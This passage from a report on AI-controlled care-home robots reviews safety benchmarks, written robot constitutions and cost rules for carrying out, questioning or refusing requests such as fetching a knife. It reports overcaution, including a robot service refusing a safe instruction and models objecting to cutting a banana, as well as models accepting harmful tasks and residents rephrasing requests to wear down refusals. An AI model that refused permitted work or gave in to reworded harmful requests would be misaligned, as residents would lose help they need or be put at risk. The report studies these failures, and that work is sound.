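| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | not tested | not tested | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

The checks clearly helped and added less than 2% to the time a task took. But there were only 13 runs. If these were a random sample of similar tasks, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 21% even though no harm occurred. The percentages also don't predict how often a delivery in a care home would go wrong, because almost every task in the test contains a trap.

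With the checks on, the four models that did no harm on the real arm each completed 11 of the 13 tasks safely. All four failed to complete the same two tasks, both involving a person: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing somebody a small knife. In some runs the robot lifted its arm and then declined, or moved the knife far from the waiting hand. In many others it never started the movement. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks, so simulation alone would have given the wrong idea of how they behave around people.

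This caution may be sensible with a cleaver. But the researchers' figure of zero harm includes no completed handover of a blade. This robot would not give a knife to the woman who wants to peel her apple. The result also doesn't show how the robot would handle a cup of tea.

Two rarer failures are relevant to residents with special diets or medicines. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on a user's plate although the user had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. In a simulated run, Gemini 4 Argon put several pills into a cup for someone who could take only one. These were the only memory failures among the better models, and both happened without the safety checks. The Dream API, a commercial robot-control service, was too cautious. After the user mentioned a peanut allergy, it refused even a safe instruction to put down a plate.

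Some harm came from clumsy movement rather than poor judgement. Grok 4.7 struck the table and the robot's own wrist camera, and in simulation GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people. The researchers did not run Luna on the real arm, to protect the operators. The better models moved more reliably but slowly, taking about four minutes per simulated task on average. That is too slow when a resident needs her inhaler and the robot must complete several small tasks to bring it.

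Improving a robot's motor skills doesn't improve its judgement. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe scenes that require the same movements, so that researchers can distinguish a failure to refuse from a lack of motor skill. When the researchers trained action models only on safe tasks, the models got better at handling objects but didn't learn to refuse, so they also became more capable of carrying out the unsafe versions. Manufacturers therefore can't assume that a robot trained on thousands of successful deliveries will refuse unsafe ones.

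### Robot constitutions

One remedy is to give the model written rules. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the model receives along with each request. Staff and relatives can read it, and a home can add rules of its own. Asimov's laws would be a very short constitution, but Sermanet and colleagues generated much longer ones from pictures of everyday scenes:

1. They took a real photograph from a home or office.
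2. An AI model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator drew it.
3. The model wrote instructions for the new scene, some desirable and some not, and rules that would prevent the undesirable ones.
4. A merging program went through the rules and kept each new one only if it neither repeated nor contradicted those already on the list.
5. To amend a rule, a model invented a situation in which it would give a bad result, then reworded it to cover that situation, and repeated this several times.

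With the best constitution, a set of written rules, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84.3% on the ASIMOV benchmark, against 58.6% without rules. Each figure is the average of two very different conditions. In the normal one, the constitution raised the score only from 83.6% to 87.7%. In the other, the researchers told the model to treat good as bad while still obeying any constitution it had, and the constitution raised the score from 33.6% to 80.9%. The constitution therefore helped mostly by protecting against a corrupted model. These comparisons somewhat overstate its benefit, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question.

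That constitution was also about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. No care home manager could check it properly, and including it in every request to the model would slow the robot down. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters scored 82.3%, which seems a much better trade-off.

Amendments greatly improved some constitutions' scores, raising one from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds. But amending Asimov's Three Laws lowered their score from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and 67.7% after ten. One amendment added minimising harm to the First Law's flat ban on injury, so that a robot could perform life-saving surgery. A robot has to make a similar judgement when serving a resident hot tea. The score fell mainly in the corrupted-model condition, perhaps because "minimise harm" leaves more room for interpretation than "do not injure".

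Written rules also fail when a model applies them too literally. In a live video trial, the model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. It could easily object in a similar way to a resident peeling an apple. The model also objected to cutting an egg because it counted the egg as a living thing, which the researchers regard as a moral question on which people disagree. Sermanet and colleagues say that people should review any constitution (a set of such rules) before use, and that their own are for research, not for deployments that need safety guarantees.

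The safety policy in the RoboRisk experiments works in much the same way, because both the robot's main model and the checking model receive it as written text. It is the better evidence because a robot acted on it. In simulation, the check on incoming requests stopped about half of the harmful requests, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the same policy, refused the rest. However, Zhu and colleagues didn't test the policy without the checks, so its separate effect is uncertain. In some runs, Gemini 4 Argon appeared to ignore the policy.

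### When the home wants different priorities

A care home may want its robot to respect privacy or independence even when the model would normally put something else first. Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *ROBOT VALUES*, tested whether models follow instructions to do this. Their benchmark, RobotValues, has 8,707 generated household scenes, each with several reasonable actions that serve different values. In one, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor or try to comfort her.

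The researchers tested ten small open models used in robotics. Left to choose, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When told to prioritise a value they already favoured, the models picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When the instruction went against their preference, the figure fell to between 13% and 25%, about the same as choosing at random. It stayed low even when the model had correctly identified which value each action served.

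A robot told to put privacy first might therefore still come into the room to check on a resident who is getting dressed. The problem may be fixable, since training on the benchmark raised one model's score from 18% to 78% on the conflicting cases. The larger models in the other tests may also follow instructions better. RobotValues provides little evidence about the knife, though, because it filtered out actions that overlooked major safety concerns, leaving only conflicts between acceptable options.

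### Taking away a mobility aid

A robot can also injure a resident by removing something the resident needs. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024) told language models that they controlled a robot with arms and would receive accurate descriptions of its camera images. They asked the models to rate whether each task on a list was acceptable and whether it was feasible. The list included 31 harmful tasks, described as objects to move or facts to pass on, without naming the abuse. All four models in this part of the study accepted removing a person's mobility aid without permission.

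Someone in a care home could order a robot to take away a mobility aid without meaning harm. A cleaner might tell it to clear a corridor where residents have left their walking frames, or a confused resident might insist that his neighbour's frame is his own. A resident left without a frame may try to walk and fall, or stay in her chair until somebody notices. A wheelchair user left without the chair may be unable to leave the room.

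Azeem and colleagues treat a model as unsafe if it accepts even one harmful task, much as engineers would ground a new aircraft after a critical part failed in an early test. This standard is strict but reasonable for an order that could leave someone unable to move. The experiment was modest, since the models only filled in a table and no robot carried out the tasks.

The four models date from 2024 or earlier, the generation of GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, which the same study tested for discrimination. Today's leading models refuse obviously harmful requests far more reliably, as Claude's record in EmbodiSafety suggests. But "move the frame to the store room" doesn't sound harmful, and it is uncertain whether current models would refuse it. The closest recent tests are the RoboRisk tasks that a robot should refuse outright, but the examples that Zhu and colleagues describe in detail involve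 a phone and a bowl of water. Any maker could answer the question for its own robot in an afternoon by testing it with a walking frame and a few differently worded requests.

### What the scores leave out for frail residents

The ASIMOV scenarios are based on injuries that took people of all ages to hospital. Older people are included, but the scores don't show separately how well a model judges risks to someone with thin skin, difficulty swallowing and a tendency to fall. Some care-home injuries may rarely appear in the source data, because staff treat them on the spot or find them only hours later. The people who labelled the scenarios might also disagree with an experienced nurse about whether a full mug is a minor or a serious hazard.

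GrandGuard comes closer to representing care home residents, since it consists of chatbot requests that are risky for older users. The danger in such requests can be easy to miss. For example, "Can I have my evening tablets?" is harmless unless the person has forgotten that she took them an hour ago. A chatbot only has to answer well, but a robot also has to notice the empty blister pack on the table, work out whose it is and keep hold of the tablets while she reaches for them.

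The tests also tend to give the model the facts it needs to recognise the danger. In RoboRisk, the user tells the robot about the allergy. A resident with dementia might not mention it, and a camera cannot detect that a resident takes blood thinners. Without access to his care record, a robot whose model had a perfect score could still have brought the Selkirk resident the lunch he choked on.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports finding no benchmark that scores, from start to finish, how well real robots carry out what real users want over repeated sessions, and none that measures on a robot how long it takes to notice a danger and respond. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's information sheet for its robotics reasoning model, tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work. That includes healthcare and any other setting where a malfunction could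 foreseeably injure someone, which would cover handing hot drinks to frail people. Before buying a robot that fetches things, a care home should ask which model it runs on and whether the terms of use allow it in a care home.

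## Deciding whether to carry out, ask or refuse

When a resident asks for a fruit knife, a robot whose AI model correctly recognises the knife as dangerous still has to decide whether to carry out the request, ask a question first, or refuse. Any of these can be a mistake, since even a question takes up somebody's time and may get a false answer. Designers can compare the options with simple arithmetic, although the result depends heavily on the numbers they put in.

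### Options between yes and no

Carrying out a request means bringing the object as asked. Asking means waiting until somebody has answered a question. Refusing means telling the resident that the robot won't bring the object, so a robot that never turns up hasn't refused but has left a task undone. There are also options between a plain yes and a plain no:

- **Offering a safer substitute.** The robot suggests a peeler with a guard, or an apple that the kitchen has already sliced. It should say openly that this is a substitute, and it has to check the substitute too, because apple slices are dangerous for a resident who needs puréed food.
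- **Fetching under supervision.** The robot brings the knife only if a carer will be in the room while the resident uses it. This lowers the risk but takes more of the carer's time than a quick yes or no.
- **Calling staff.** The robot passes the decision to a nurse or carer and tells the resident so. If nobody answers within a set time, the robot should treat the silence as a no and keep the call open.

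Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, give some evidence that it is useful for a robot to be able to ask for clarification or propose an alternative. In their simulation, a robot receives commands of uncertain risk and can do either of these, comply, or refuse in four different ways. When they removed the options to ask or propose an alternative, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%, and the robot became much worse at refusing the right commands. The simulation used equations to represent people, so the size of the effect may be very different with real residents.

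### Conditions for accepting a request

Some requests fail before anyone needs to weigh up costs. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a command. For a resident who asks for scissors, they would be:

1. **Knowledge.** The robot knows how to fetch scissors.
2. **Capacity.** It is physically able to fetch them, so its gripper works and it can reach the drawer.
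3. **Priority and timing.** It is free to go now, and is not already taking an inhaler to somebody else.
4. **Social role and obligation.** The resident's role gives her the right to ask the robot for this.
5. **Permissibility.** Bringing her the scissors breaks no rule, including rules about harm.

When the robot refuses a task, it gives the failed condition as the reason. For example, if it lacks the knowledge, it says that it does not know how to do the task.

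Briggs and Scheutz wrote the last two conditions as a logical rule. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue that goal and is not permitted to leave it undone. A supervisor's wish creates an obligation, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. An action is unsafe if it could harm anyone, and the robot is then permitted not to do it.

The word "possibly" makes this test very broad, because serving any cup of tea could possibly harm a resident. However, the rule only allows the robot to decline such tasks and doesn't require it to. The rule also doesn't specify how likely or serious a harm must be before the robot should decline.

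The researchers demonstrated the rule with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no support ahead, so it refused and gave that reason. The person repeated the order, and the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it. The robot accepted the promise and, when told again, walked off the edge.

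The software accepted the promise without checking it. This is harmless when a researcher is standing there with open hands, but a resident might tell a robot that the nurse has already agreed to the scissors. She may be right, or she may be remembering a conversation from last year. If the harm could be serious, the robot should check with the nurse or the care record before it accepts what she says.

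In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues describe a care home resident who asks a robot to follow her because she needs help in her room, while the robot is supposed to stay in the common area. They count it as a mistake if the robot simply goes. That seems right for a robot with a fixed post, but a flat refusal could be much worse, since her neighbour may be lying on the floor. The robot should stay where it is and call a carer. If a request fails one of the conditions, the robot shouldn't do the task itself, but it still may not be safe to ignore the person.

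To check whether its actions are permissible, the robot also has to predict their consequences. An article about this research in The Conversation gives the example of a kitchen robot told to lift a knife and walk forward while a chef is standing in front of it. Both actions are ordinary, but together they could kill the chef.

### How to word a refusal

Briggs and colleagues tested how harsh a robot's refusal should be. Fifty-eight Americans watched videos in which someone asked a robot for a hint in a board game or to look for money in another player's wallet. The robot replied with either a mild question about whether the person should be asking or a rebuke. Participants found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint, and it made the robot clearly less likeable. They found the mild question a little too soft for the wallet request, but it did not make the robot significantly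 less likeable. The researchers suggest erring on the mild side when in doubt. This is good advice for care homes, where most people who ask for something dangerous have done nothing wrong.

A robot may also have more than one reason to refuse. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues studied commands that were both wrong and difficult for the robot, such as throwing hot coffee at somebody. Their results suggest that the refusal should always include the moral reason. If a care robot refuses to bring a knife and says only that it can't reach the drawer, the resident may ask a visitor to get it. The full reason may be private, but the robot can truthfully say that it has to check with a nurse first.

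A clarifying question can wrongly suggest that the robot is willing to carry out a harmful command. For example, if a resident says that she wants to hurt herself and asks for a knife, a robot that asks whether she means the small one or the large one implies that it would bring either. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) presents a method for commands that are both ambiguous and morally problematic. The robot can explain that it may not do the action with either object, instead of asking which one the person means.

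### A rule based on costs

The five conditions leave open what to do about requests that are probably harmless but could end badly. For these, a designer can compare the expected costs of the three responses. Let *p* be the probability that carrying out the request leads to serious harm, *H* the cost of that harm, *R* the cost of refusing a harmless request and *A* the cost of asking a question. Assume for now that the answer always reveals whether the request is harmful. The expected costs are:

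- carry out: *pH*
- refuse: (1 − *p*)*R*
- ask: *A*

Refusing causes a loss only if the request was harmless, so *R* is multiplied by 1 − *p*. Carrying out the request has a lower expected loss than asking if *pH* < *A*, or *p* < *A*/*H*. Refusing has a lower expected loss than asking if (1 − *p*)*R* < *A*, or *p* > 1 − *A*/*R*. The robot should ask if *p* is between these two thresholds.

Suppose a wrong refusal is as bad as 10 questions and a serious injury is as bad as 1,000, with one question as the unit (*A* = 1). The robot should then carry out the request if the probability of harm is below 1/1,000, or 0.1%, and refuse if it is above 1 − 1/10, or 90%. It should ask if the probability is between these two values.

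The range is this wide because asking is so much less bad than making either mistake. The range shrinks as *A* increases and disappears when *A* reaches *HR*/(*H* + *R*), about 9.9 here. Above that value, the robot should never ask. It should carry out requests with a probability of harm below about 1% and refuse the rest.

### When the answer may be wrong

Real answers are less reliable. A resident who means to hurt herself may say she wants to peel an apple, and a confused resident may say yes to whatever the robot asks. If asking catches only a share *d* of the harmful requests and the robot carries out the rest, the expected loss from asking is *A* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*.

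In the earlier example of the apple and the knife, the probability of serious harm is 5%. Asking the resident has a penalty of 1 and identifies half of the harmful requests, while asking a nurse has a penalty of 5 and identifies 99%. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them in a care home.

| Response | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0.05 × 1,000 | 50 |
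| Ask the resident | 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 | 26 |
| Refuse | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Ask a nurse | 5 + 0.05 × 0.01 × 1,000 | 5.5 |

If the resident's answers were perfectly reliable, asking would have a penalty of 1 and be the best choice. When asking catches only half of the harmful requests, its penalty is almost three times that of refusing. A designer who counts a question such as "Are you sure?" as a safeguard may be wrongly assuming that residents' answers are reliable.

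The ranking depends most on the probability of harm. With the other numbers unchanged, the cheapest response is:

| Probability of serious harm | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| below 0.2% | carry out |
| 0.2% to about 0.8% | ask the resident |
| about 0.8% to 25% | ask a nurse |
| above 25% | refuse |

A resident who is well, alone and used to peeling apples probably belongs in the first row, so the robot should just bring her the knife.

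If the nurse is alone on the floor at night, the burden of a call may exceed 9, which makes refusing the better choice. Refusing is also better if she catches fewer than 91% of the harmful requests, perhaps because she is new and doesn't know the resident.

The cost of a wrong refusal, *R*, may be more than 10 if the resident then gets up to fetch the knife herself. If one wrong refusal in 50 ends in a fall as bad as the knife injury, *R* rises by 20 and the expected cost of refusing rises from 9.5 to 28.5, which makes refusing worse than asking the resident. The formula also ignores the harm that can follow a correct refusal if a woman with suicidal thoughts stays alone in her room, so the robot should alert staff whenever it refuses because of suicide risk.

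A substitute changes the numbers. If a guarded peeler reduces the loss from the worst likely injury from 1,000 to 100, the expected loss is 5 for carrying out the request and 3.5 for asking the resident, so the robot may not need the nurse. Bringing the apple already sliced removes the need for a knife, and it is the best option so far if the kitchen's time and the resident's disappointment add up to a loss of 3. But peeling the apple may be one of the few things she still does for herself, and her disappointment will grow if she gets slices every day.

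All of this assumes that the robot can estimate *p*. In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, a robot that always complied caused harm with 70.2% of risky commands. A robot that refused whenever its noisy risk estimate exceeded a fixed limit caused harm with 25.8%. A trained robot caused harm with only 0.5%, but it refused almost twice as often as the robot with the fixed limit.

### The CATWAY study

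Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, a study from the Czech Technical University in Prague with data from November 2026, applies a cost rule to robots that use language models. It covers four kinds of instruction. A clear one can go ahead as stated, an ambiguous one has several reasonable meanings, and an infeasible one needs something the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from somebody without the authority to give it. Derner set these costs:

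| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists might talk the robot into it.

If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, then under these costs the robot should carry it out when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 5.3%), refuse when it is above 60%, and ask in between. At 5%, carrying it out has an expected cost of 1.00 and asking has an expected cost of 1.05, so the robot would bring the knife. That was the worst choice with the illustrative numbers above. Breaking a safety rule often injures nobody, so a cost of 20 may be reasonable for Derner's purposes, but a care home could not adopt the table unchanged.

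CATWAY estimates the probabilities and makes its decision as follows:

1. It asks the language model ten times which of the four descriptions fits the instruction.
2. It asks the model once to rate the instruction's ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1.
3. A statistical formula turns the ten votes and three ratings into a probability for each kind of instruction. Derner fitted the formula to 432 labelled household instructions so that the probabilities would be calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the instructions with a 5% probability of being unsafe really are unsafe.
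4. It chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. If that is a question, it adds the person's reply and then decides between carrying out and refusing.

Derner then tested the unchanged formula on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for an assembly robot and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home navigation benchmark. The tests used three small models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average cost per instruction.

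| Method | Household | Assembly and delivery | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Model chooses after reading the costs | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Model chooses without the costs | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Model plans and acts without a check | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

CATWAY was significantly cheaper than these three alternatives in all 18 household comparisons and in about half of the others, and never significantly more expensive. It carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any model, even after a scripted person insisted.

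This doesn't establish that CATWAY is safer. The models that chose without the costs carried out only one unsafe instruction between them, so nearly all of CATWAY's advantage came from avoiding other mistakes. CATWAY also needs eleven model calls per decision instead of one, and it held back more often, carrying out 72% of the clear household instructions compared with 92% for those models.

In two of the six model settings, a version that used only the ten votes never carried out a clear instruction. The votes were often unanimous, but in those settings the formula left slightly too much doubt after ten identical answers, so the robot questioned every clear instruction. For Gemma 4 without reasoning, all 42 unanimous "clear" votes on the assembly and delivery instructions were right, but the robot still questioned each of those instructions. Adding the ratings for ambiguity, infeasibility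 and risk solved the problem.

A care home could run into this failure more easily, because it would set a higher penalty for harm. Derner's formula implies that if the penalty for carrying out an unsafe instruction were 1,000 instead of 20, the votes-only version would question every clear instruction in all six settings. Derner tested the full method with penalties of up to 100 and it still worked well on the assembly and delivery instructions, but nobody has tested it at 1,000.

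The study has other limits. All decisions were about text, and no robot moved. As in other benchmarks, the models received the relevant facts in writing. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants using only the calibration data, but defined the variants and the selection method after seeing test results. Outside the household set, two simpler methods fitted to the same data did about as well as CATWAY. The results are therefore better evidence for setting costs explicitly and calibrating the probabilities than for CATWAY's design.

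### Too many questions

If CATWAY treated residents' requests as it treated the household instructions, it would question or refuse five or six of every 20 clear requests a home made in a day. Too many questions can also make the answers less reliable. A nurse who has approved the last thirty requests may approve the next one without looking, and if she catches fewer than 91% of the harmful ones, the robot in the knife example would do better to refuse than to ask.

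Residents can lose patience too. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, guidance on assistive robots in social care, Menon warns that people who find a robot's behaviour tiresome may ignore it or switch it off, and then miss its safety alerts. Menon suggests that the robot drop or delay less important prompts when this becomes likely. A written agreement with a resident about when she may have a knife would also reduce how often the robot needs to ask.

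Some questions are welcome, however. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about robotic furniture. The interviewees often wanted the furniture to ask before it moved or closed a drawer. Four people are too few to settle much, but their answers suggest that how much a question bothers someone depends on what it is about. A resident may be glad that the robot checks before it drives towards her but feel insulted if she has to justify wanting a knife.

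### Residents who ask again

A resident whose request is refused may rephrase it. Derner cites a benchmark in which rewording a request changed the rate at which an AI agent acted on it by tens of percentage points. If each new wording independently has a 10% chance of persuading the robot to act, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 41%.

Some people repeat an order after a robot objects to it. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a robot to knock down towers of cans, including one it had just built. The robot protested, but gave in after three repeated requests. Roughly a third to a half of the participants stopped before it gave in, so the protests clearly had an effect, but the rest carried on. A person was secretly controlling the robot, so the experiments didn't test whether software could keep refusing.

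The robot can treat a rephrased request as the same request and keep its earlier decision until it learns something new. Repeated requests are also informative, but they are hard to interpret. A resident who asks for scissors four times may be in distress, or she may want to cut off a label that is scratching her neck. When a resident keeps asking, the robot therefore has good reason to call a carer rather than change its decision by itself.

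### Trust after a refusal

People seem to trust a robot more when it refuses an obviously dangerous request. Kuzmenko and Shvai also gave 54 people written scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something risky, such as lifting a crate that is too heavy for it. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust at 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused and expressed concern, and 6.20 when it refused and offered an alternative.

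Most participants were aged 18 to 24 and lived in Ukraine, and every request was clearly risky. The results therefore don't show how an 82-year-old would feel about a robot that wrongly refused her a fruit knife. Derner cites a user study in which people preferred a robot that tries something over one that refuses.

Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, measured how people's trust in a robot changed after it declined to help them. Thirty-eight people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that at one point declined to help for 30 seconds. Half were told only that it was busy, and the others that it had to help someone leave the building first. On a ten-point scale, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 in the first group and from 7.95 to 4.74 in the second. By the end of the game, it had recovered to only 6.21 in the first group, but to 7.89 in the second.

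An explanation may therefore do little to reduce the immediate disappointment but help a good deal later. In the game, the robot came back and helped, which probably contributed to the recovery in both groups. A care robot that says it will ask the nurse has to return with an answer. The benefit may be smaller for a resident with dementia, because she may forget the explanation and remember only that the robot upset her.

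### Unequal treatment

The same rule can affect residents very differently. A woman whose speech is slurred after a stroke may get more questions from the robot because its software has more trouble recognizing her words. A man in a wheelchair may wait longer because the cameras detect him less reliably. Lee and colleagues recommend testing such systems for errors across different bodies, mobility aids and ways of speaking, and providing another way to give commands, such as buttons.

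Some differences in how the robot treats residents reflect real differences in danger, but others come from poor sensors or crude assumptions. Derner suggests monitoring how often a person confirms an instruction unchanged after the robot asks about it. A care home could calculate this figure for each resident. If one woman has to confirm half of her requests while her neighbours confirm a tenth of theirs, and staff know of no reason for the difference, the robot is probably misjudging her.

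### Putting a price on harm

Many people will object to putting a number on how bad an injury is. Derner calls these numbers "a preference rather than an estimate", so no experiment can show that a serious cut is as bad as 1,000 questions. A home that wrote this number down might also struggle to defend it to the resident's family.

A home that lets its robot act at all has already accepted some trade-off between harm and questions, even if nobody has written it down. If the robot carries out requests with a one-in-500 chance of serious harm without first asking a question that would always prevent it, the home is treating that harm as no worse than 500 questions. Writing the number down lets residents, relatives and staff debate it.

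People may not need to agree exactly on how bad an injury would be. In the knife example, with a 5% probability of harm, asking the nurse has the lowest expected loss if the loss from an injury is set anywhere between about 160 and 9,000. People whose estimates differ by a factor of fifty could therefore still agree to ask her.

More seriously, the rule adds together costs to different people, so saving staff enough minutes could outweigh an injury to one resident. As with hot drinks, a home can first set a yearly limit on each person's risk, then use the cost rule only to choose among responses within that limit.

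## Designing a safe fetch task, step by step

The 82-year-old woman whose dementia varies during the day has asked for a knife to peel her apple. It is morning, she is clear-headed, and the nurse has agreed on condition that a carer stays with her until the knife is back in its drawer, so the robot may fetch it. The robot still has to find the right knife, carry it past other residents and get it to her safely, and somebody has to make sure it is returned.

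At each of these steps, a designer can ask what could injure someone, what would prevent the injury, and how the robot can stop without creating a new danger. The table shows one possible design.

| Step | Main hazard | Safeguard | Safe way to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the speaker | A neighbour or the television gives the order | A carer confirms who is asking | Stay put and call a carer |
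| Confirm the object | The robot mishears and brings something else | She touches a picture of the knife | Fetch nothing |
| Check the care plan | The approval is out of date | Each approval covers one person, one knife and one hour | Treat an expired approval as a refusal |
| Find and inspect | The knife is dirty, damaged or the wrong one | One marked slot, a camera and a scale | Leave the knife and lock the drawer |
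| Grasp | The knife slips out of the gripper | The robot picks up a closed box with the knife inside | Put the box back |
| Carry | Someone runs into the blade or takes the knife | The box stays locked | Stop clear of doors and handrails |
| Approach | She startles, or the carer has left | The robot comes slowly from the front and checks for the carer | Wait out of her reach |
| Hand over | She cuts herself or drops the knife | The robot puts the box on her table and the carer opens it | Keep the box locked |
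| Watch | She becomes confused, or a neighbour comes in | The carer stays | The carer takes the knife |
| Retrieve | The knife stays in the room | The task stays open until the slot registers the knife | Keep alerting staff |
| Record | The next shift doesn't know what happened | Automatic log and a note from the carer | Leave the entry open |

Experiments on blades and handovers give little reason to trust a robot with a bare knife near a frail person, which is why there is a case for using a locked box even for a fruit knife.

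### From the request to the drawer

Voice alone is a poor way for a robot to find out who wants what. Caleb-Solly, Dogramadzi and colleagues tested a mobile robot called Kompaï with eight people aged 64 to 78 in a studio flat (*Exploiting Ability for Human Adaptation to Facilitate Improved Human-Robot Interaction and Acceptance*). Participants could talk to the robot or use its touch screen, while a hidden researcher steered it. They mostly used the screen after having trouble with speech recognition in the first task. In the next task, having the robot carry and deliver something, errors fell for everyone except two women, one of whom had been chatting to the robot and the other to herself. A robot that treats overheard talk as an order could go to fetch a dangerous object, such as a knife, that nobody wanted.

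Touching a picture is more reliable. For someone who tends to say yes, a choice between two or three pictures is better than a yes-or-no question. But a neighbour can touch the screen too. The carer has to be in the room anyway, so she can confirm who is asking. For a glass of water, the robot could skip this check.

The nurse's approval should name the resident, the knife and the time the approval expires. Anything the resident tells the robot after the nurse approves the task is a request and can't change the approval's terms. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose building this distinction into the AI model by giving it the task and the safety requirement as separate inputs. In their example, a guest asks the robot to enter a room that the homeowner has barred it from, and the request doesn't change the homeowner's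 rule. Their position paper includes no experiments and leaves open whether a model would keep the task and the safety requirement separate when instructions conflict.

Inspection is easier if the robot has little to choose from. If a single knife is kept in a marked slot with a scale underneath, the robot doesn't have to recognise the right one among twenty. A camera can detect a broken tip but may miss a loose handle or traces of raw chicken, so staff still have to wash and check the knife. With a drink, the most important property may be invisible, since a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, as Tsai and colleagues point out. The robot therefore needs a temperature sensor.

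### Carrying a blade

The collision limits for industrial robots assume blunt contact. Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, began to collect data on edges and points by dropping weights on 117 pig dew claws and 39 chicken drumsticks, which they used in place of human hands. They struck each one three times with a wedge, a sharp corner or the edge of a thin metal sheet, at speeds ranging from 0.2 to 2 metres per second. They concluded that contacts below 0.5 metres per second can avoid open wounds, and that faster ones sometimes can if the robot and its load are light enough.

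A care home can't use 0.5 metres per second as a speed limit for knives. The wedge and the corner had angles of 90 degrees and the sheet was 1.5 millimetres thick, so all three were far blunter than a kitchen knife. The results also varied greatly with the type of skin. The corner cut pig skin at 496 newtons on average but chicken skin at 78, and an old person's thin skin may be closer to the chicken's. Most importantly, the weights came straight down, and the researchers did not test a blade sliding along the skin, which is how a knife normally cuts.

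Carrying the knife in a closed box avoids the need for a separate limit on contact with sharp objects. If a resident with a walking frame bumps into the robot, she hits blunt plastic, and the ordinary collision limits apply. The box also keeps passers-by from taking the knife.

### If the robot held out the knife itself

Getting the **orientation** right is awkward for a gripper, because a robot that picks up a knife by the handle ends up pointing the blade at the person. To offer the handle, the robot has to hold the blade by its flat sides, with the tip towards itself, and leave the whole handle free. If the gripper covers half the handle, the person's fingers will be close to the blade's edge.

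Researchers have worked on choosing such grasps automatically. *Affordance-Aware Handovers with Human Arm Mobility Constraints* (2020) describes a method that picks the grasp according to what the receiver will do with the object, and the meeting point according to how far she can move her arm. In work by Biagi, Onfiani and colleagues (2026), the robot adjusts the object's position and angle in real time to suit the user's hand and next task. *Fast and Comfortable Robot-to-Human Handover for Mobile Cooperation Robot System* reports that a robot successfully delivered scissors, a mug and a can to a hand in any position, with 30 trials for each object. The same person received the object every time, so the result is weak evidence that the handover would work for people whose hands are stiff or shake.

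**Height and reach** matter because a resident who leans out of bed to take an object may fall. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* describes a trial in which ten workers took objects from a robot arm at five distances. All ten had to lean forward at the farthest distance, and six at the second farthest. Five flinched as the robot moved into place at the closest distance, and three at the second closest. The comfortable range was therefore narrow even for people in a workshop. For a resident in bed, the range also depends on the mattress height, the bed rail and which arm is stronger.

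*Assistance to Older Adults with Comfortable Robot-to-Human Handovers* describes a system that uses cameras and a mechanical model of the human arm to find a meeting point where the person doesn't have to work much against gravity. Pepper, a humanoid robot, then handed objects to elderly people in a nursing home, and the distance and the zone they had to reach into were satisfactory. This is the closest match to the care-home setting, but a comfortable reach doesn't establish that the robot lets go at the right moment.

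### When to let go

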